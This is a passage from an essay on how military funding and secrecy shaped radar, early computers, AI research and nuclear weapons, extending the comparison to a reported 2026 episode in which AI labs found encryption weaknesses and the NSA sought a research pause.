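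Patents give firmer evidence for part of Forman's argument. Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-started* (2020) used data on all the inventions that OSRD funded and found that wartime spending shaped what Americans invented after the war and where they did so. Patents record inventions rather than ideas in physics, so this supports Forman on the direction of technology more than on the character of the science.

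### Frontier labs as contractors

Forman's mechanism depends on the funder having few rivals. In 1950, a physicist who wanted an expensive instrument had almost no source of funding besides the military. Frontier labs get money from consumers, companies and investors as well as Pentagon contracts, so military money should have less influence on what they study. It could still affect particular teams, such as those working on cyber operations, long before it affected a whole company.

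For the same reason, the Radiation Laboratory is a poor model for a company like OpenAI. The government created it for one purpose and closed it when the war ended. Bell, General Electric and RCA are better comparisons. They added government contracts to their existing businesses, then took what they had learned back to civilian markets. Cheng and Katzke expect AI companies to follow roughly this pattern, but wartime contractors could expect the emergency to end, while the rivalry with China has no foreseeable end.

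The companies of 1940 argued with the government about patents but not about how the armed forces would use radar. They had little reason to, since most of them wanted the same victory as the government. Anthropic, however, has argued with the Pentagon about use. According to The Cairo Review, its models were already in classified systems when it refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits, and the dispute became public in early 2026. A lab that wants to refuse a customer whose aims it does not share has to rely on its other customers and on the law.

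## How early computing grew on military money and mostly stayed open

In the 1940s the armed forces paid for nearly every important computer, though computer makers later found plenty of customers outside the government. Governments kept some of these early machines secret and publicized others. The US Army showed ENIAC to reporters about three months after it was ready for testing, while Britain hid a comparable machine, Colossus, for some thirty years. One part of the US Navy built secret computers, while another paid universities to publish their designs. All of these machines used similar electronics, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference in secrecy.

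### ENIAC and Colossus

The Army wanted ENIAC to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim for a given distance. John Mauchly, who taught at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, proposed an electronic calculator in August 1942, and the Army ignored him. When he tried again the next spring, he had a contract within six weeks. Flamm, in *Military Roots* (1988), suspects that the Army changed its mind because it needed another supplier. The Navy had just taken over a team at the National Cash Register Company that was working on a calculator for the Army. Flamm infers this mainly from the dates.

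Leading civilian scientists in the wartime research agency fought the ENIAC project because they doubted that electronic parts were reliable enough. The machine had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, any of which could fail during a calculation. Presper Eckert, the Moore School's best engineer, made it work. It cost almost $800,000 and wasn't ready for testing until November 1945, after the war ended. It was first used for a hydrogen bomb calculation, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing. The Army showed the machine to the press but kept the calculation secret.

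Engineers led by Tommy Flowers of the British Post Office built Colossus to help the codebreakers at Bletchley Park break the cipher that the German army used for its most important teleprinter messages. The machine read an intercepted message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second, generated possible key patterns electronically, and scored how well each one fitted. The codebreakers followed up the best scores. The first Colossus had about 1,500 tubes and ran at the end of 1943, and ten were in use by the end of the war.

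Other governments would have learned from a description of Colossus what kind of cipher Britain could break, but very little from a description of ENIAC, which was built to calculate firing tables. The American armed forces guarded radar jamming more closely than radar for a similar reason. After the war the British authorities broke up most of the Colossus machines, and Flowers burned his plans on orders. Details became public only in the mid-1970s, and until then ENIAC was credited as the first large electronic computer.

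Some of the knowledge spread through the people who had it. Max Newman, whose section at Bletchley used Colossus, founded a computing laboratory at the University of Manchester, where engineers ran a small experimental computer in June 1948. Newman could not tell them about Colossus, but he knew that a machine with thousands of tubes could run reliably. American codebreakers learned everything through a wartime exchange and apparently built close copies.

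It is hard to say how much computing lost through this secrecy. Colossus was a specialized machine that its operators set up with switches and plugs, so a description published in 1945 would mainly have shown that large electronic machines worked, which ENIAC showed a few months later. Flowers and the British companies that might have built on his work probably lost more than the field as a whole did.

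### A design anyone could copy

ENIAC was slow to change from one problem to another because operators had to reset switches and cables by hand. The Moore School group proposed storing the program in the machine's memory alongside the numbers. An operator would then only have to load new instructions to change the task, and the machine could modify its own instructions as it ran. Nearly every computer since has worked this way.

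In the spring of 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann, who was also working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, wrote up the idea in a draft report on EDVAC, the planned successor to ENIAC. Herman Goldstine, the Army's representative at the Moore School, sent out copies. Only von Neumann's name was on the report, though many of its ideas came from Eckert, Mauchly and their colleagues, and the dispute over credit has never fully ended.

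In the summer of 1946 the school taught the design to outsiders in an open course. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University attended, then went home and built EDSAC, which first ran in 1949 and was probably the first full-scale stored-program computer to go into operation. James Pendergrass, a Navy codebreaker, also attended and persuaded his secret unit to take an interest in general-purpose computers.

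The report's circulation also prevented anyone from patenting the design. Eckert and Mauchly resigned in the spring of 1946, after the university pressed them to sign away their patent rights, and set up a company. The Army's patent lawyers then ruled that the ideas in the report had been public for too long to patent, so neither the Army nor the inventors could stop others from building such machines.

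The government still had power over who got the work. In 1948 Eckert and Mauchly's company failed a security clearance, and it lost several important contracts before officials cleared it. They were already losing money on a missile-guidance computer, and in early 1950 they sold the company to Remington Rand, an office-machine maker. Their design for a commercial computer, UNIVAC, became a success under the new owner.

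### The codebreakers' company

During the war, National Cash Register's plant in Dayton, Ohio, reportedly built about 1,200 codebreaking machines of some 140 types for the Navy. In 1945 the Navy wanted to keep the engineers, but they turned down civil service jobs, and the company wanted to go back to making office equipment. Two reserve officers, Howard Engstrom and William Norris, suggested starting a private firm instead. Seventeen companies refused to invest before the two men found a backer with Navy connections. Engineering Research Associates (ERA) opened in St. Paul, Minnesota, in January 1946. It did not yet qualify for large government contracts, so the Navy bent the rules and split the work between ERA and the backer's existing company. Forty of the 51 people in ERA's founding technical group came from the Navy's codebreaking office in Washington.

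In 1947 the Navy gave ERA its thirteenth task, a general-purpose computer code-named Atlas that could replace many of the single-purpose machines. ERA's engineers took the logical design from von Neumann's new project at Princeton and much of the engineering from Whirlwind, a computer under construction at MIT. They delivered Atlas in December 1950, and it was fully operational within a week. ERA could use what these open projects had learned, but its own work was secret and they saw little of it.

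Much of this work later became public. ERA's survey of computing technology began as another Navy task and became a standard handbook after the company published it in 1950. A Russian translation followed in 1952 and seems to have influenced Soviet designers. A year after delivering Atlas, ERA got permission to sell a version of it as the ERA 1101. It built only one 1101 but twenty of a more advanced successor. By one estimate in *Military Roots*, ERA accounted for 80 percent of the value of computers sold in the United States through 1952.

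ERA's people also spread what they knew. Norris went on to run Control Data, a leading maker of scientific computers, and brought along Seymour Cray, who became the best-known designer of supercomputers. Ralph Palmer, an IBM engineer who had served in the Navy's Dayton laboratory, built up the group that took IBM into electronics. The Navy kept the codebreaking itself secret but released much of the engineering within a few years. A government could do something similar with AI by classifying an intelligence agency's uses of a model while the developer sells the same model to everyone else.

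### The Navy's universities

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for much of the open work. Congress approved it in 1946, while politicians were arguing over a civilian science foundation. President Truman vetoed one version of that foundation in 1947, and it was not created until 1950. Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief, supported the ONR on the understanding that it was largely temporary. By the end of 1948, the ONR was funding about 40 percent of the country's basic research. In computing, it paid for machines at several universities and for conferences and publications. Members of its staff also helped found the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society.

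The Army, the Navy and later the Atomic Energy Commission funded von Neumann's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He and his colleagues published its logical design in a series of papers from 1946 on and sent working drawings to five other centers, including Los Alamos. Engineers in Sweden, Israel and Australia built unofficial copies. *Military Roots* also counts BESM, a computer in Moscow, among these copies, though its designers also used their own ideas.

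So the American armed forces paid for a design that probably helped their main adversary, but they also benefited from its openness. For example, nobody in 1946 knew how to build a reliable memory, and each group could borrow from the others' attempts. Los Alamos used its copy of the machine for secret work on the hydrogen bomb. The commission kept weapon designs secret under the Atomic Energy Act but had no comparable reason to hide the computer that ran the calculations.

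### Whirlwind and SAGE

Whirlwind, the most expensive of the early American computers, began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. Jay Forrester, a graduate student at MIT, led the project. A simulator has to respond immediately to the pilot's actions, and Forrester's first design, an analog computer, was too slow. In October 1945 he heard about ENIAC and EDVAC at a conference and switched to a digital design.

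Whirlwind's budget grew from $875,000 to several million dollars. For fiscal year 1949, MIT asked for almost $1.5 million, about 80 percent of ONR's budget for mathematics research. To defend the project, Forrester's group drew up a list of future military uses, including missile guidance and air traffic control, that would cost $2 billion over fifteen years. ONR was not convinced and cut the funding. In 1950, a review panel found that Whirlwind had no suitable mission.

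By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the Korean War had begun. George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defense, realized that a computer built to respond to a pilot in real time could also track incoming bombers. The Air Force became Whirlwind's main sponsor, and MIT's new Lincoln Laboratory developed the machine into SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radar stations sent reports over telephone lines to direction centers, where computers combined them and displayed the aircraft on screens. Operators used the screens to identify intruders and direct fighters toward them.

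The Air Force opened the first center in 1958 and finished the last of 23 in 1963. The whole system cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion and was out of date by the time it was finished, because missiles had become the greatest threat.

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE, earned more than $500 million from the project and at the peak had 7,000 to 8,000 employees working on it. More than half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing in the 1950s came from the Air Force, according to Noble in *IBM Research Center*. IBM also learned to build core memory, which Forrester had developed for Whirlwind. Core memory stores each bit in a tiny magnetic ring, magnetized in one direction for a 1 and in the other for a 0. It was faster and far more reliable than the tubes it replaced, and most computers used it until the early 1970s. MIT licensed it widely and collected $25 million in royalties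 from nongovernment sales.

SAGE also gave the industry many of its programmers. The nonprofit company that wrote the software had trained more than 10,000 employees by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. The company didn't try to keep them and wouldn't match higher salary offers. IBM used what it had learned from SAGE to build an airline reservation system, SABRE, for American Airlines. Both systems had to handle messages from many places at once and keep a single current record.

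### The government's share of research spending

By 1950 the US government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computer development. The National Research Council estimates that the government provided about three-quarters of the money in the computer field before 1960. Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* gives a lower starting figure for research and development by computer manufacturers alone, and follows it to the end of the century.

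| Period | Federal share of computer makers' research and development |
| --- | --- |
| 1950s | About 60 percent |
| Mid-1960s | About a third |
| 1975 | 22 percent |
| 1980 | 13 percent |
| 1990 | 6 percent |
| 1997 | 0.4 percent |

The federal share fell for most of this period because companies were spending much more of their own money. IBM sold more than a thousand of its 650, a small business computer announced in 1953, and more than 12,000 of a later model, the 1401. American sales of computing equipment grew from $1.5 billion in 1960 to $55.1 billion in 1980. Federal contracts still paid for about 35 percent of IBM's research and development in 1963, and they kept growing in dollars even as their share shrank. The figures for the 1990s are less reliable, partly because the official statistics put each company in a single industry and IBM was moving from hardware into services.

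Military demand had helped create this civilian market. IBM's managers saw no commercial future for computers until the Korean War, when Thomas Watson Jr., the president's son, persuaded his father that the government would take about twenty. IBM paid for the development itself and called the machine the Defense Calculator, later renaming it the 701. Even the 650 went ahead partly because IBM's Washington office promised to sell fifty to government users.

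Universities never became independent in the same way. From the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, federal agencies still supplied 65 to 75 percent of their money for research in mathematics and computing. Flamm also found that the government remained the main buyer of the fastest computers long after businesses were buying most of the others.

### ARPA and academic AI

AI started with little money, much of it private. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. The Air Force paid for Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program, through the RAND Corporation, a research institute it had founded. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky began at MIT in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a card-punching machine.

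The scale of military funding changed in 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office. The Pentagon had created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to prevent further technological surprises. The office's first head, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, hoped that people would think and work together with computers. He thought AI would help commanders control their forces, and he defined AI broadly enough to include language, vision and theorem proving. A large MIT project on shared computers spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford became the other main centers of AI research.

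The National Science Foundation (NSF) sent proposals to outside reviewers, but an ARPA program manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of the agency. Most of these managers were researchers on leave from universities, so a small group of colleagues decided what the field would study. For the first ten to fifteen years, the leading AI researchers could regard their work as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications", according to the National Research Council.

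### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield and other critics of the Pentagon wanted to reduce its influence over American science. The Mansfield Amendment barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress soon weakened the rule, but research managers already understood that they would have to justify their spending in military terms.

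The military kept funding AI after the amendment. ARPA's money for MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford hardly fell, but the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results. Some managers responded just by rewriting their project descriptions. Licklider returned to run the computing office in 1974 and found much less freedom to start new work. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes him recalling that ARPA's director rejected proposals without milestones and seemed to think that more milestones made a proposal better.

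The NSF raised its computing office's budget for basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, but this did not make up for the military's cuts. A law meant to free universities from the military had made the research that the military still funded more focused on military needs. The law was not the only cause of this shift. In 1969, ARPA's computing office had begun to set up a formal AI program with its own budget line, and a separate budget attracts scrutiny.

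The new demand for results hurt a speech-recognition program that ARPA started in 1971. ARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on systems meant to understand about 1,000 words. One of Carnegie Mellon's systems came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. ARPA canceled the planned second phase.

### Strategic Computing and the chip programs

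In 1983 ARPA, by then called DARPA, proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a $600 million program that focused heavily on AI. Officials worried about Japan, which had begun a national project to build a new generation of computers. DARPA promised a vehicle that would drive itself across hostile terrain, an assistant that would respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands, and a system to advise naval commanders in battle. Nearly half the money went to companies, and the program's schedule included planned breakthroughs.

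Some computer scientists objected that their work might end up in weapons that fired on their own. Others thought the demonstrations took time from basic questions. Flamm judges that this "massively expensive program" had hardly any effect. That is accurate for the promised AI industry but somewhat understates the effect on speech recognition, which DARPA began to fund on a large scale again in 1984 as part of the initiative. Dragon Systems developed its technology partly on DARPA contracts, and in 1997 it sold one of the first programs for dictating ordinary continuous speech.

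Two Pentagon programs on computer chips offer a rare comparison between open and restricted research in the same field and period. DARPA's program, which began in 1978, let researchers publish, classified nothing and required only an indirect connection to defense. It funded the university work behind Sun Microsystems' first products and a simpler, faster type of processor that several companies adopted. Another Pentagon office started a program in 1980 that required direct military relevance and restricted publication. It spent more than $900 million, but few of its chips reached military equipment. The armed forces took so long to buy electronics that even good chips were old before anyone installed them, so secrecy was probably not the main reason so few were used.

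### Edwards on military aims

The historian Paul Edwards argues that the armed forces shaped computing as well as paying for it. In a passage from his 1996 book *The Closed World*, read aloud on the podcast The Cache Flush (2023), he calls them the single most important driver of digital computing from the early 1940s to the early 1960s. He also connects computers to the way Americans thought about the Cold War. In *Eindämmung*, a German summary of the book, Edwards describes the policy of containing communism as the image of a sealed space surrounded by American military power. SAGE fits this image well, because it was meant to let a few officers watch and control the sky over a continent from a screen.

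Military needs certainly affected the technology. Air defense required computers that responded immediately, ran continuously and exchanged data over long distances, and engineers solved these problems years before businesses would have paid them to. The founding of ARPA's computing office also supports Edwards. In *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, Kita (2003) traces the office to the Kennedy administration's demand for better military command systems and argues that Licklider's later reputation as the father of graphical, interactive computing doesn't fit the early 1960s.

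But the researchers often led their sponsors. Forrester had his computer before he had a military use for it, and he wrote the $2 billion list of uses to save his budget. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory used a fund for advanced research to build a 65,000-word memory without asking the steering committee. Edwards accepts much of this, and the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* quotes him as saying that SAGE originated with academic scientists and engineers rather than with "military imperatives". In his book he calls the process mutual orientation, in which researchers taught officers what computers could do and learned from them which problems would bring in money.

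Edwards's argument is weaker on business computing. Haigh argues in *Computing the American Way* that the computer industry's most important ancestor was the office-machine business, in which IBM, Burroughs and National Cash Register had decades of experience before anyone built an electronic computer. They already knew how to sell and service machines for payrolls and accounts. Military money probably had more influence on when these companies moved into electronics and which technologies they could buy ready-made than on how their customers used those technologies.

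Researchers' freedom to follow their own interests also depended on what the sponsor would tolerate. ARPA gave AI researchers great freedom in the 1960s and took some of it back in the 1970s, while still funding the same three universities. The academic AI groups got most of their money from ARPA, so they had to supply milestones when it asked for them. IBM could have survived a similar change in military policy by then because, like today's frontier labs, it had a large civilian business.

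## Whether the knowledge can be kept from spreading

A secret government AI project would be worthwhile only if the state could keep its findings from rivals for as long as its lead mattered. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. People who expect control to fail think rivals will steal the knowledge, work it out themselves or read it in print before secrecy does much good. The forecast that contracts will draw the labs in depends much less on secrecy. The armed forces let most knowledge about radar and computing become public but guarded particular uses, such as jamming and codebreaking.

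Few technical secrets last forever, so secrecy works if it lasts as long as its keepers need it to. In 1942 the United States needed to stay ahead of Germany until the war ended. A government that learns of a flaw in banks' encryption has to hide the flaw until the banks have replaced that encryption, which could take a decade.

### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but lost them to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb program in 1941 and soon began passing documents to Soviet intelligence. British security had cleared him, and the Americans accepted that clearance when he came to the United States with a British team in late 1943. From August 1944 he worked on implosion at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had relaxed compartmentalization. In June 1945, about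 six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier in Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, had separately volunteered information on implosion, so Soviet officials could check each spy's information against the other's.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb on August 29, 1949. The CIA had reported the month before that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. By that estimate, the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies. Soviet physicists already had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. They built the American design first because they knew it worked and because failure was dangerous under Lavrenty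 Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project.

A shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet project as much as missing knowledge did. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb laboratory, recalled that this saved about a year on the first reactor. The lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying is also about a year.

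American security officers also dealt with more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, usually through loose talk. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the project leaked its most important secrets despite extraordinary efforts to protect them. He was right, but the leaks helped a country that was going to build a bomb anyway. The secrecy had also served its original purpose by lasting through the war against Germany.

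### The missing papers and the graphite measurement

The physicists' censorship of fission papers also drew attention to their work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet air force lieutenant who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, searched American journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses to his discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

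Flerov's letter probably mattered less than is commonly believed, because Soviet agents in London had already obtained a British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible. But his reasoning was sound and didn't depend on espionage. When a government suppresses a whole subject at once, attentive outsiders can infer that the subject is important.

The usual example of successful censorship is the carbon measurement that Fermi agreed to keep secret in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the practical choices were heavy water, which is scarce and expensive, and graphite, which is a form of carbon. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples were impure. The German project relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and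 bombers later put out of action. According to the usual account, German physicists would have seen that Bothe was wrong if the *Physical Review* had printed Fermi's figure.

Historians have doubts about this account. Mark Walker, who studied the German project's records, found that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had identified boron as a likely contaminant in 1941. Army officials understood that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much while Norway could supply heavy water. In early 1942 they decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the project small. The project still had no working reactor in 1945. Publishing Fermi's figure might have given Germany a cheaper route to a reactor, but a bomb would also have required an industrial effort that its leaders had declined to make. The physicists gave up very little by withholding one number,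 so the decision was reasonable even if it did not affect the outcome.

### GCHQ's head start

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, lost its monopoly on a discovery within a few years, even though no spy stole it and no one there published it. In the late 1960s the British armed forces expected to need far more secret keys than couriers could deliver. James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, came across a wartime Bell Laboratories report about scrambling telephone calls. In that scheme the person receiving the call added noise to the line and then subtracted it, so the caller needed no secret. Ellis realized that written messages might work similarly. In January 1970 he proved in an internal paper that encryption without a shared secret key was possible in principle, but he could not find a practical method.

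Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old mathematician, joined GCHQ in September 1973 and heard about the problem from a colleague. He solved it in about half an hour one evening with a method based on multiplying large primes, essentially a special case of RSA. Malcolm Williamson, a friend at the agency, tried to find a mistake in the idea and by early 1974 had devised what is now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

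The Stanford and MIT researchers knew nothing of this when they arrived at the same methods in 1976 and 1977. Ellis's concept preceded its open publication by about six years, Cocks's method by three to four, and Williamson's by about two. GCHQ gained little from the work because computers were then too slow to make the methods practical for its customers. It disclosed the work to the public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

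By contrast, IBM and the NSA kept the attack on ciphers secret for about sixteen years. These few cases suggest that an important mathematical secret may last from two to sixteen years. A method that many people need, as businesses needed a way to exchange keys, seems likely to be rediscovered sooner than an attack that only specialists would look for.

Outsiders besides the Pennsylvania physicists have rediscovered weapon design. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory paid young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a credible implosion design. They had no plutonium, though, and the difficulty of getting it has limited the spread of nuclear weapons far more than the difficulty of getting a design.

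AI researchers have already rediscovered an unpublished method in months rather than years. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper describing how it was trained.

### What the labs found in 2026

Most encrypted internet traffic depends on public-key cryptography that uses either RSA or elliptic curves. Cryptographers have long known that a large enough quantum computer could break both, and in 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved post-quantum replacements based on different mathematics. Nobody has built such a computer yet, so most organizations expected to have years to switch.

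In their joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the public was in no immediate danger and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not say in the statement whether they had found the same weaknesses. Even so, two competing labs made progress on the same kind of problem at about the same time, so it is hard to assume that a third could not.

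These findings are separate from the papers Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the attack in those papers would need an astronomically large quantum computer. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the NSA has announced no plans to drop the lattice-based standard it is moving to.

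On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of systems that hold classified information to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies and warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. The move may also require replacing some equipment, because many devices check their own software with a cryptographic signature built into the hardware. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the agency that protects civilian infrastructure said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

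*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that eight technology companies endorsed the advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in which British officials confirmed to The Register that there was an undisclosed discovery. The warnings did not calm the markets. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) says that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, lost more than a fifth of its value.

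No official named the weak algorithm, but outsiders began to work it out within days. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their attempts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from an unnamed source that P-256, one such curve, was "broken", a term cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to carry out. The head of the network company Cloudflare, which the government or the labs had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

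These guesses may be wrong, but they show Flerov's problem in a new form. The government could not tell people to hurry without also telling rivals roughly where to look.

### The pause and the proposed rules

The companies and the government have spoken on the record about the discoveries and the warning, but almost everything known about the pause in research and the planned restrictions comes from anonymous sources.

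*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the Trump administration and the AI labs began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work. The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

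The Reuters report of December 6, which Geo News carried, makes the strongest claim. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, with Google pausing in November. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions.

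The same two people described rules that the NSA had drafted and shown to the companies. AI industry researchers would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would see any significant codebreaking result first, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

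The proposal goes well beyond the voluntary review of the 1980s, because a clearance rule would let the government decide who may do the research.

### The case for a pause and the objections

Officials had two reasons to want the work to stop, and the reasons are not fully consistent. One was that less research would leave less to steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the research, since the labs are responsible for their own security, and use it to break encryption.

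The other reason was that banks, hospitals and government offices need time to replace weak encryption before anyone can exploit it, and every new result that leaks shortens that time. But defenders also need to know how bad the weakness is and which systems to fix first, and finding out takes more research.

On a podcast broadcast on December 6, Sam Altman called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work should proceed and "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case, so he did not commit OpenAI to the same arrangement for biology or for AI research in general. The day before the broadcast, OpenAI had signed a joint statement citing Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Altman could consistently believe that officials should decide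 and hope they decide against a long pause.

Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wants the labs to disclose dangerous findings carefully and work with the security agencies, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that a few companies or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She wrote two days before Reuters described the proposed rules, so she was not responding to them. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her general argument has a good record in cryptography, but it is weaker for the weeks after a serious discovery, when one more published step might turn a theoretical weakness into a working attack.

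Soghoian, who expects foreign companies to do the research anyway, also distrusts the agency in charge because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots," he told Reuters, in a remark that Wheatley quotes. In his own article he asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If it did, its secrecy deprived everyone else of years in which they could have replaced the encryption without rushing.

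He also worries about the secrecy's effect on the public. Because the experts who know the details cannot discuss them, system owners are acting on rumors, and a rushed upgrade can take important services down. This is a fair criticism of how officials handled the warning, but it does not show that they should have published the attack.

The proposed rules might also remove researchers from the work. All three companies employ foreigners, who generally cannot get American clearances. The companies would have to seek exemptions or leave the research to Americans, and one of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results. In 1942 the Manhattan Project depended on refugees from Germany, Hungary and Italy and cleared them. A clearance system strict enough to exclude Fuchs would probably have excluded some of them too.

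### A two-month pause and the Chinese lag

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If American labs made no progress during a 60-day pause and Chinese labs kept working at full speed, a 90-day lead would shrink to 30 days.

Other estimates give the Americans a longer lead. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The table applies the same subtraction to each figure. It also extends the pause to the end of June 2027, the latest date by which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their systems to post-quantum encryption. The last column assumes, for illustration, that an American lab made a discovery on October 1, 2026.

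| Chinese lag | Lead left after 60 days | Lead left if the pause lasts until June 30, 2027 | When a Chinese lab would make the same discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 30 days | None; about 6 months behind | Late December 2026 |
| 4 months | 2 months | None; about 5 months behind | Late January 2027 |
| 7 months | 5 months | None; about 2 months behind | Late April 2027 |
| 14 months | 12 months | About 5 months | Late November 2027 |

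A short pause would fit within every estimate of the lag, but a pause that lasts until the two companies have protected themselves would exceed all but the longest. Most organizations will need more time than the companies. Before the discoveries, NIST had proposed phasing out RSA and elliptic curves by 2030 and disallowing them after 2035, and it now plans a faster schedule. Even fourteen months would not be enough to replace the encryption in most of the world's equipment, so secrecy can at best protect the most important systems while their owners replace theirs.

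The arithmetic is crude. The lags describe general ability, and nobody outside China knows how much effort its labs are putting into codebreaking. The American findings also came from unreleased models, which are ahead of the public models used to estimate the lags. But China may have unreleased models too, and some of the discoveries could be older than the table assumes, since the talks VandeHei describes began in the summer.

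The pause also affected only cryptography. The labs kept improving their models, and a better model may quickly make up the two lost months once the work resumes.

Theft matters more than any of this. If Chinese spies can take a result as soon as an American lab has it, American research moves both countries forward, and the United States loses little of its lead by pausing. If the labs can protect their results, a pause gives the lead away. Officials who asked for a pause presumably had little faith in the labs' security. Better security would therefore do more than a long pause, because it would let the research continue without helping a rival.

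### Ideas, weights and know-how

The bomb project had to protect ideas, materials and skills, and anyone who stole one still needed the others. The parts of frontier AI also spread in different ways and at different speeds.

Ideas spread fastest, because a researcher can describe a new training method over dinner and another lab can rediscover it without any contact. Sometimes it is enough to know that a problem has a solution. Anyone who read about Hiroshima in 1945 learned that an atomic bomb worked, which had been the largest uncertainty for every other country. Every codebreaking agency likewise learned from the announcements of December 2026 that some widely used encryption has a mathematical weakness that an AI model can find.

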